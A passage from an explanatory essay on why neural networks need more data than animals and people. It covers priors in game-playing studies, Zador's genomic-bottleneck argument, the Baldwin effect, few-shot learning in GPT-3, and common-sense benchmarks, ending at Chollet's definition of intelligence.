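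He accepts that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other method. But he objects that new cases keep arising that are unlike those in the data, and that networks handle them badly. To show this, he describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat a number. The numbers were in binary, so 7 was 111, and all those used in training were even. The networks then repeated some even numbers that were not in the training data but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

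The network failed on odd numbers because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so its training data had no example in which the output unit for the last digit should turn on. A billion more even numbers would not have helped, because the limit came from what the data left out. Some odd numbers in the training set would at least have given that unit something to learn from. The disagreement about common sense is partly about whether the world's text and video contain the equivalent of those odd numbers. Chollet, who had made a similar point in 2017, later based a definition of intelligence on how well a system handles situations its designers did not prepare it for.

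Marcus thought deep learning was not suited to common sense. He gave examples of questions that people can answer without any training, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. Today's chatbots answer them easily. That is real progress, although these questions have been in print for a decade and so no longer test how a system responds to a new situation.

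He proposed combining networks for perception with older, rule-based AI for reasoning, though critics of scaling have never agreed on an alternative. He doubted that training on video, which LeCun was already recommending, would be enough, because such a system would still need a great deal of data and lack explicit rules.

### A video game without familiar cues

If people learn games quickly because of what they already know, they should slow down when that knowledge is no use. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They made several versions with the same underlying layout and gave each to a different group of 120 people. The players knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

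| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders work only with an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures: spikes and monster look like treats, key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
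| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Dummy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are disguised at once | about 20 | about 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

With plain blocks, players could no longer use their knowledge of what particular things are for. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with blocks only 42 of the 120 did. A block on a plain background still stands out as something worth investigating. The dummy blocks removed that clue too, and players did much worse. Dubey and colleagues concluded that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, help more than knowing about keys and spikes.

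The researchers tested whether a cluttered screen is simply harder for any learner to read. They ran a reinforcement-learning agent on disguised versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

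The experiment is strong evidence that priors account for much of human speed, but they may not account for all of it. In the plain version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, or just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million. At the same rate, people would have made about 60,000 inputs in the 20 minutes they spent on the fully disguised game, still far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. However, those players could still use some of what they knew, including how gravity works and what the arrow keys do. Many others gave up, so the average may understate the difficulty.

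The experiment also does not show where the priors come from. Nobody inherits knowledge of keys and ladders, but Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions that mattered most in the game are also the ones that appear earliest in infancy. As in the looking-time studies, these assumptions could be either innate or learned early.

Priors can also do harm, as they did for Seligman and his béarnaise sauce. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. All 30 human players took her for the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

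### Building the assumptions in

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the opposite experiment by giving a machine human-like assumptions. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains kinds of objects, some of which move by themselves or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object disappears. It is not given the rules of the particular game, and with ten kinds of object there are more than 10³⁷ possible sets of rules.

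As it plays, EMPA infers which rules best explain what has happened in the game. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that have not yet touched, because those contacts are the most informative. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate possible moves and picks a good plan.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. People saw only plain coloured blocks, so they could not rely on pictures, but they still typically learned a game within about 1,000 moves. The researchers measured efficiency by combining how many levels a player won with how few moves that took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games and better than people's on about two-thirds of the 90. A version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's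 deliberate exploration with random moves, it also failed at many games.

EMPA shows that the right assumptions are enough for human-like speed, at least in a small world that suits it very well. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, whereas DQN-style systems must find the objects in the pixels. The rules it could consider were also written in the same description language as the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the match is less close, and they do not rule out that a network could learn such assumptions. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that, in a later test on ten games, a model that reasons explicitly in this way solved all ten within ten lives, and the median person solved nine. Language models playing on their own never got past one level of any game.

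### What became of the Atari gap

Meanwhile, networks with no such built-in rules have become far more efficient. Researchers now measure this with the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 1.85 hours of play on each of 26 games. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains. The professional from the DQN study still sets the human level, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes.

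In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Their system learns a model of each game and plans by trying out moves inside it. After about two hours of play, the network passed the human average, which would have seemed very unlikely in 2015.

EfficientZero V2's average depends heavily on a few games, though. It beat the professional on only 15 of the 26 games. It scored about 14 times the human level on Breakout, 12 times on Demon Attack and 7 times on Asterix, and these three games make up more than half of its total. On Frostbite it scored 1,136 points against the professional's 4,335. On Private Eye, a detective game with few and distant rewards, it scored 100 against 69,571.

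The system scored zero on Freeway, where the player earns a point by getting a chicken across a busy road. An agent that begins with random moves may never get across, which leaves it no reward to learn from. A person who sees a chicken and a road has a fair idea of what to try. Some other networks score above 20 on Freeway with the same amount of play, close to the professional's 29.6, so the zero is a weakness of this system and not of networks in general.

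EfficientZero V2 still held the overall benchmark record in July 2025. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that averages 110% of the human score across the benchmark, whereas most earlier systems trained a separate network for each game. Frostbite remains difficult, and in a November 2026 comparison in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best average score after two hours was 2,419, from a method published in 2023.

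With more play, networks do pass the professional. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives average Frostbite scores of 5,183 and 4,561 for two systems after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours. That is roughly 23 times the professional's practice. The original DQN had more than 450 times the professional's practice and still fell far short. The scoring conditions differ somewhat between the studies, but the improvement is clear, and no upper limit on networks' scores has appeared in this game. The amount of practice a network needs still varies enormously between games. In *PlayTrain* (2026), networks trained from scratch matched the human average on six of eight new games, after 1 million steps on one and 81 million on another.

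All these networks begin each benchmark knowing nothing about chickens or roads. Large pretrained models have this knowledge, so they are a fairer test of the objection Lake and colleagues anticipated. In *Frog Soup*, Li, Hao and Fulop (2025) found that language models trained to reason could play the Atari game Frogger without practice. However, *AI GameStore* reported in February 2026 that, on a set of 100 games, the models usually reached only 10 to 30% of the human level on the games where they made progress, and took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The people in that study had two minutes per game, according to *VISTA* (2026).

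Newer results come from different games, so they do not measure how much of this gap remains. In November 2026, *Game2Player* reported that the strongest commercial models got about 60% of the way through the tasks in a set of downloadable games. The same researchers trained two much smaller models on a large and varied collection of games, and both gained more than 20 percentage points on games outside that collection. Harlow's monkeys got this kind of benefit from varied practice, but DQN never showed it.

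## Evolution as a source of prior knowledge: the reply of 2019 and its limits

The networks in the Atari tests start with random connection strengths, which no animal does. In 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued that this difference explains much of why animals seem to need so little data.

Zador first pointed out that some artificial systems train on far more labelled examples than a child could plausibly get. One system for answering questions about pictures used more than ten million. A child who asked a question every three seconds, day and night, would need about a year to hear that many answers. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and others therefore supposed that children learn mostly without labels, by a method researchers had yet to discover. Zador doubted that any such method could be the whole explanation, because many animals have no time to use it.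 A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

Elaborate behaviour can also appear without teaching. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and layout, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome rather than from clever learning. He put this more bluntly in slides for a talk: "Animal learning is no better than machine learning."

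He still saw a role for learning. If two species end up equally capable, the one that is nearly competent at birth will outcompete the one that needs a month of practice. But an animal that eats fruit can inherit only a tendency to look for trees, and has to learn where the fruit grows near its home.

Burrowing and the squirrel's nut-cracking are weak examples for the argument about common sense, because that argument concerns new situations. Zador's cases in which an inherited structure makes learning fast are more relevant. Rats have *place cells*, brain cells that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores an open space outside the nest, so the ability to form maps is innate. The rat learns the contents of each map, and the cells form a new one in each new environment. Zador calls the innate part "scaffolding" and suggests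 that people may learn faces and language in a similar way.

If Zador is right, it is a mistake to compare a network's training with an animal's lifetime, because training has to supply both what the animal inherited and what it learned. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would describe the process about as accurately as "supervised learning".

Part of his case is out of date, because language models soon no longer needed labels. His point about newborn animals does not depend on labels, though. In a later column for The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, he applied the argument to language models, which are trained on many orders of magnitude more language than a toddler needs to learn to speak.

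### Learning at two timescales

Zador describes learning as an inner process and evolution as an outer one that contains it. Learning changes an animal's brain during its life, while evolution changes the starting point from one generation to the next and "rewards" an animal only through the number of its offspring. Harlow's monkeys went through something similar within one lifetime, as hundreds of earlier problems prepared them to learn a new one in a single trial.

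In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a small simulation to show how learning can help evolution even though animals do not write what they learn into their genes. Each simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, and only one combination of present and absent connections is useful. The gene for each connection can fix it as present, fix it as absent, or leave it for the organism to set by trial and error.

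Without switches, selection cannot guide evolution toward the right combination of connections, because an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Evolution has to find the right combination by chance among 2²⁰, or about a million.

With switches, a partly correct set of genes becomes valuable. Suppose an organism has k switches, its other connections are all correct, and it can try n random settings in its life. Its chance of finding the right combination is

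1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ.

With 1,000 tries, the chance of success is about 0.1% for 20 switches, 3% for 15 and 62% for 10, and success is practically certain for five. Organisms that inherit more correct connections therefore succeed sooner and leave more offspring, so the correct genes spread. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

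In the simulation, the learning organisms found the solution after far fewer than a million births. Evolution without learning never found it. Even if evolution alone had produced one perfect organism, mating with an ordinary partner would probably have broken up the organism's combination of genes.

The last few switches tended to be left for learning to set, not fixed genetically. An organism can set them in a few tries, so inheriting the settings gives little advantage. Evolution in this model produces a learner that starts close to the solution and learns the rest quickly, which is what Zador's argument requires.

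The simulation also depends on the organisms' unlearned ability to recognise the right combination of switches when they find it. Without this ability, they would keep changing the switches. Hinton and Nowlan point out that it has to exist before the Baldwin effect can work. In machine-learning terms, the animal must already have a suitable reward.

They were cautious about applying their result to real biology. Their problem is an extreme case, with a single solution and no reward for near misses. If natural evolution can usually proceed by small improvements, the effect matters much less. They also gave each connection its own gene, which would be impossible for a real brain.

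### The genome is too small to hold a trained brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits of information. Even if every letter helped to build the brain, together they would supply only about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador estimated how much information a full wiring diagram of the brain would take. With about 100 billion neurons, specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so listing all their targets would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without recording connection strengths. That is around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit per connection would be about 17,000 times more than the genome can hold.

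In a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel used this mismatch to argue against the idea that evolution is the human equivalent of pretraining. He gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which assumes a full byte per letter. Correcting this doesn't change his conclusion, since the wiring list would still be about 150,000 times too large. Leading models also take up terabytes. Patel infers that evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained model's parameters. He thinks evolution more likely produced good loss functions and good *hyperparameters*, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. The brain's equivalent of training the parameters would then happen after birth.

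This is a strong objection to one version of the reply, in which everything an animal's ancestors saw counts as its own training data. However much those ancestors saw, their descendants inherit at most 0.75 gigabytes of information. But this limit rules out only an explicit list of connections, not knowledge that follows from a short set of rules. The deer mice show that quite specific behaviour can be inherited in some such form.

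Very small brains do not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of which neurons connect to which would need at most 90,000 bits. The worm's genome could hold about 200 million bits. In mammals, the wiring has to be compressed to fit in the genome, a constraint Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*.

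He suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because rules short enough to fit through it are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, as evidence that a larger genome could have evolved in humans. But even a genome that large would be thousands of times too small for the human wiring list, so the comparison supports his idea only modestly.

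### What a small genome can carry

A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Real neurons carry molecules on their surfaces that help growing fibres find the right partners, and a limited set of these molecules can guide a great many connections. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, describes brain development as following compressed rules of this kind instead of a lookup table.

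Reusing a circuit also saves space in the genome. Much of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to repeat a similar circuit, and the areas for vision and hearing have similar wiring. Convolutional networks also use repetition, applying one small pattern detector across a whole image. The genome can also specify how experience changes connections and which things an animal learns to associate, as it probably does in Garcia's rats. Drives, rewards and a timetable for what to learn at each age take little space to encode.

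A short description may still take a lot of work to carry out. Zador's example is the rule "find the network that plays Go as well as possible". Together with the rules of Go, it specifies the best possible network, but someone still has to find that network. Similarly, an inherited goal can be very short to describe and still leave the animal a lot to learn in its lifetime.

A network's wiring can give it an ability even if learning never adjusts the strength of any connection. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, gave networks random connection strengths, froze them and searched for connections to remove. The remaining network sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories with about 83% accuracy, compared with roughly 10% for removing connections at random. But the search used 5,000 labelled pictures. Recording which of the network's roughly 334,000 connections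 to keep also takes a great deal of information, so the experiment doesn't show that a short wiring diagram would be enough.

### Squeezing networks through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that included Zador, tested how short such a description can be. They used a large network, which stood for the brain and did a task such as recognising digits, and a smaller one, which stood for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them. Running it for every pair built the whole large network.

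To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the image experiments. They then tested a newly built large network before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Size of large network (parameters) | Compression | Result before training | Result after ordinary training |
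|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, an Atari game | 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

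A random network scores about 10% on either image task. On BeamRider, the starting score remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. A description hundreds of times smaller than a network can therefore preserve most of the network's skill, at least on these tasks.

The results were mixed when the researchers tried new tasks. A "genome" for digits did not help a network learn to recognise clothing, and even slowed it down a little. But a "genome" for CIFAR-10 photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained connection strengths did, although it was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the network with the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower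 than starting from scratch, apparently because those layers were too specific to the original photographs.

The experiment with the running animal provides the best evidence for Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions. Ordinary networks often learned to make the animal tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The networks built from a compressed description made it run normally. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, these networks also adapted much faster than direct copies of the ordinary ones.

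The most important result for the argument about data, however, is disappointing. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. This surprised Shuvaev and colleagues, who distinguish a good start from faster learning. Zador's reply requires both, because an animal with common sense has to learn new things quickly as well as perform well at birth.

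The search for a "genome" also took a lot of computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 500 rounds included 5,000 passes through the training pictures. Each round also copied learned connection strengths back into the "genome", which real animals cannot do. The method compressed networks by a factor of hundreds or thousands, whereas a human brain needs a factor of something like 600,000. The researchers point out that in principle a much larger network needs only a slightly larger "genome", but they did not test the method at anything near the scale of a brain.

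### Inherited rewards

Patel's essay mentions that evolution may have found loss functions. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, made the fullest case for this in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Engineers usually train a network with one simple loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages, together forming a curriculum.

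He draws on the work of Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a world model. The *steering subsystem*, in older regions such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate reactions and rewards. It also has its own crude senses, which can detect things like faces and threats.

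Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain how the two could work together. The steering subsystem makes a person flinch when something small and dark rushes towards the body. Part of the learning subsystem constantly tries to predict that flinch from everything else the person knows. It learns that spiders often come before flinches, and after a while the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm. The genome needed to contain only a crude detector, a reaction and a way to learn what predicts the reaction, not the word or even a full description of a spider.

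Patel compares a reward to a line of computer code, so even a thousand of them would fit easily into a small genome. Marblestone also cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual types in the steering regions than in the cortex. His theory predicts this, because innate circuits need molecular labels to tell particular cells apart, while a general learning system can repeat the same few types.

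The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows what most of those cells do. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, describes Byrnes's theory as very speculative, and could not say how much of the genome goes into building the steering subsystem. His examples also concern fear and social life more than physical common sense. A reward might make an infant watch moving objects, but the infant would not learn from the reward alone that a hidden object still exists. On that point, Marblestone mentions research, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, that builds into a vision system the assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another.

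### Can human text replace evolution?

Nobody can rerun evolution, so developers need another way to give a network prior knowledge. In the autumn of 2025, two well-known researchers disagreed about whether pretraining on human text can do this.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that training a language model does not give it a prior. In a September interview, *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, which makes sense only if the learner can later find out whether it was right. An animal can do this because it acts and sees what follows. A language model learns what a person would say, and Sutton argued that in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Patel objected that in next-token training the model does make predictions and learn from its errors. Sutton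 replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

He also denied that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour, saying, "Squirrels don't go to school." He believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He wants machines to learn from their own experience from the start.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, replied in October that animals do not do that either. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability that evolution built in and that the zebra cannot have learned by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He accepts that the result is unlike an animal and compares it to a ghost,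 because it comes from imitating documents that people wrote.

Patel raised the genome problem here too, and suggested that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the brain's connection strengths. But he thinks that during pretraining the network both absorbs facts and develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. He wants to remove many of the facts and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too much on their memory.

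*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives some experimental support to the view that pretraining prepares a network to learn. Gan and Isola made small random changes to the parameters of pretrained language models and checked whether the models got better at particular tasks. Improvements were rare in small models and became steadily more common as the models got larger. Gan and Isola then tried thousands of random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning on tasks in mathematics, programming and chemistry. Learning by random guessing would be hopeless for an untrained network, as it is for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms when all 20 switches are open.

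In a simpler version of the experiment, a network had to continue a curve. Random changes to the network were useful after pretraining on several types of curve, but not without pretraining. After pretraining on a single type, they produced little variety. Riopelle's monkeys also benefited from varied practice. Gan and Isola caution that some of the gains on language tasks came from better formatting of answers. Those tasks were also of kinds common in text, so the gains on them don't resolve Sutton's complaint about the physical world.

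Sutton's argument is weakest where developers can check a model's answers, because reinforcement learning then supplies the feedback he says is missing. When Patel pointed to success at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is computation, while people have to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience. The two positions therefore differ most over common sense, where text describes much of what happens but gives a model no chance to try anything.

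### Does evolution explain the gap?

Zador's reply does undermine the common comparison between how much data networks and animals need. A network starts with random connection strengths and an animal starts with an evolved brain, so their learning tasks differ, and the ratio of their training data does not measure how good their learning methods are.

The reply is less successful as a defence of networks. If people inherit mainly learning rules and rewards, they still acquire most of their particular knowledge after birth, from far less data than a network uses. Evolution would then explain this efficiency, but the claim that people learn more efficiently than networks would still be true. That claim would be weaker only if people inherited much of the knowledge itself, and the size of the genome limits how much they can inherit.

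Patel adds an objection that does not depend on the genome. If pretraining had caught up with evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill with little training. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he reports that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes, and that the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The objection is serious, but it describes the effort companies put into making a product reliable, which may be much more than the minimum needed to learn the skill.

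On the ceiling claim, the small genome favors builders of networks. Whatever evolution passes on to a newborn child fits into 0.75 gigabytes, less than many phone apps and films take up, so an artificial system would have room for it. But something that small can still take a great deal of searching to find. Zador estimates that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution is also an inefficient search, because selection uses little more information from each life than the number of offspring it produced. Training a network adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples, and Zador thought that artificial evolution might be much faster than natural evolution.

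Researchers have so far reproduced only parts of what the reply describes. The compressed networks of Zador's group started well but learned no faster afterwards. EMPA learned quickly, but only with assumptions that its designers wrote by hand. Other researchers are trying to give networks useful priors by training them on artificial data first. None of these methods has yet produced a learner with an animal's range of abilities, so it is still unknown how hard it would be to rediscover what evolution found.

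## Few-shot learning in large language models since 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a network trained only to predict text but able to learn many new tasks from a few examples. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Earlier language models usually needed thousands of labelled examples and a further round of training for each task. GPT-3 needed only a prompt, typically containing 10 to 100 examples, and its parameters did not change.

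OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. Without examples, it got 77% of two-digit additions right. With examples, it got all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and about 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers also gave it definitions of invented words. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 used the word in a sensible sentence about an excited little sister. This contradicted the argument Marcus had made two years earlier, using his own invented word "schmister", that deep learning could not learn from a definition.

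"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, noted two limits on its findings. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and it was unclear whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognised one from its training. Most of the later debate is about these two points.

### A prompt, step by step

If a user types only "cold → hot, tall → short, early →", a large language model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises these lists in turn. A mechanism called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for the last arrow comes to reflect both the word "early" and the relation between the words in the first two pairs. The network uses that list to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and "late" should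 get the highest.

The examples affect only these temporary lists of numbers, which disappear when the conversation ends.

A calculation with made-up figures shows why two or three examples can be enough. Suppose the starting chances are 60% that the arrow joins loosely associated words, 30% that it joins synonyms and 10% that it joins opposites. Suppose also that the probability of "hot" after "cold" is 0.5 if the rule is opposites, 0.2 if it is association and 0.001 if it is synonyms. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching probability, then rescaling so that the three add up to 100%, raises "opposites" from 10% to 29%. If the corresponding probabilities of "short" after "tall" are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the second pair raises "opposites" to 68%, and a third pair with the same probabilities would raise it to 91%. Learning is this quick only because the calculation began with a short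 list of rules that included the right one.

### Where the ability comes from

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference. A model trained to predict internet text improves by learning to identify which of many kinds of document it has been given, and a prompt full of examples is one more kind. Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this in 2022, when they replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones. On many classification tasks the models did almost as well as before, so the examples had mainly served to identify the type of task.

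That explanation is incomplete, though. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google consistently reversed the labels in a prompt, such as by marking positive film reviews as negative. Small models kept to the usual meanings, but the largest ones followed the reversed labels, which they could have learned only from the prompt.

Other researchers studied how networks learn from examples in a prompt. A team at Anthropic described *induction heads*, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These circuits form suddenly during training, just when the network becomes much better at using its context. Shivam Garg and colleagues trained networks on prompts that each contained points from a different, randomly chosen straight-line function. The trained networks could predict points on new functions about as accurately as the standard statistical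 method. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention layers can perform the equivalent of ordinary training steps on the examples in the prompt, without changing the network's parameters.

In-context learning also depends on the training data. Stephanie Chan and colleagues used the Omniglot characters to show that it appears when the data contains many rare items that occur in bursts, as names and unusual words do in real text. When a few items appeared evenly throughout, the network memorised them. Allan Raventós and colleagues found a threshold for the variety of training tasks. Networks trained on few functions treated each new function as one from training, while those trained on enough different functions could learn new ones.

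Chollet doubts that any of this is learning. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a language model has stored millions of small text-processing programs during training and that a prompt only retrieves one of them. If a problem has no close equivalent in the training data, he writes, the model is "helpless". The straight-line experiments are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this view, because there are infinitely many straight-line functions and the network cannot have stored them all. However, all of these functions belong to a family that the network was trained on. Common sense would then depend on whether the families a model learns from text are broad enough to cover new everyday situations.

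### Written tests of common sense

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test that a program could not pass without common sense. It uses pairs of sentences like the two about the rock and the bottle. In the only formal contest, in 2016, the best program scored 58%, while random guessing would have scored a little under 50%.

Two harder tests followed in 2019. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of the same type, and its designers removed those that simple word associations could solve. Each HellaSwag problem describes the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and offers four possible continuations. A program generated the three wrong ones, and the designers kept those that fooled other programs but not people.

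| Test | People | Early best result | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | about 92% | 58% (2016 contest) | 89% | – |
| WinoGrande | 94% | 79% (2019) | 78% | 87.5% |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47% (2019) | 79% | 95.3% |

HellaSwag went from an apparently deep failure to human level in four years. Scores on it then stopped separating the best models.

These scores may not have measured common sense. OpenAI found that 45% of the Winograd schemas overlapped with text in GPT-3's training data, although GPT-3 did only 2.6% worse on the rest. HellaSwag has a more serious flaw. When Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the opening scene with meaningless filler text in 2025, more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. The models often chose the ending that sounded most natural, whatever the story. In 2022 a group that included Marcus, Ernest Davis and other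 long-standing advocates of the Winograd challenge accepted that programs had beaten it, but denied that this had required common sense.

### Understanding or exposure

Marcus and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had tested GPT-3 differently in August 2020, by writing short stories and having it finish them. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and was now dead. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. It failed on roughly half of 157 such stories. Marcus and Davis predicted that larger models of the same kind would keep making such mistakes, because the models had learned how words go together and not how the world works.

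The blogger Scott Alexander predicted the opposite in 2022. He pointed out that GPT-3 could already answer many of the questions that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong, and he expected the next model to answer many of those that GPT-3 still got wrong. That summer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year, asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether critics would be moving the goalposts if larger models stopped making the blunders that Marcus and Davis had collected and the critics then found new ones.

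Pinker replied that whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does is a separate question from whether scaling is a good way to build capable machines. He thought the evidence was already against the idea that people work like GPT-3, since it had half a trillion words to learn from, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. (He was counting the whole text collection, but GPT-3 was trained on only about 300 billion tokens of it.) As for building capable machines, he accepted that a machine can match a person by working differently, as aeroplanes fly without flapping. He still doubted that every larger model would avoid the old blunders, but he admitted that GPT-3's abilities had already proved some of his intuitions about such networks wrong.

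His distinction is close to the one between the efficiency claim and the ceiling claim. The 10,000-year figure is good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn as a child does, but weak evidence about where its successors would stop improving.

Alexander was right about the particular examples, and today's chatbots handle the juice and the table without trouble. But part of the improvement came from patching. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, for a few months after its release ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of a trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Developers then corrected that specific answer. Chollet says that more than 25,000 people work full time on finding such failures and supplying better answers. A fixed list of questions therefore cannot show whether a model has learned about weight or has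 only had its answer about feathers corrected.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet had proposed a way around this problem in 2019. If enough data or built-in knowledge can buy any particular skill, then a score on a known task reveals little about the learner. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its various weights, his formula is roughly

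intelligence = average over many tasks of: skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

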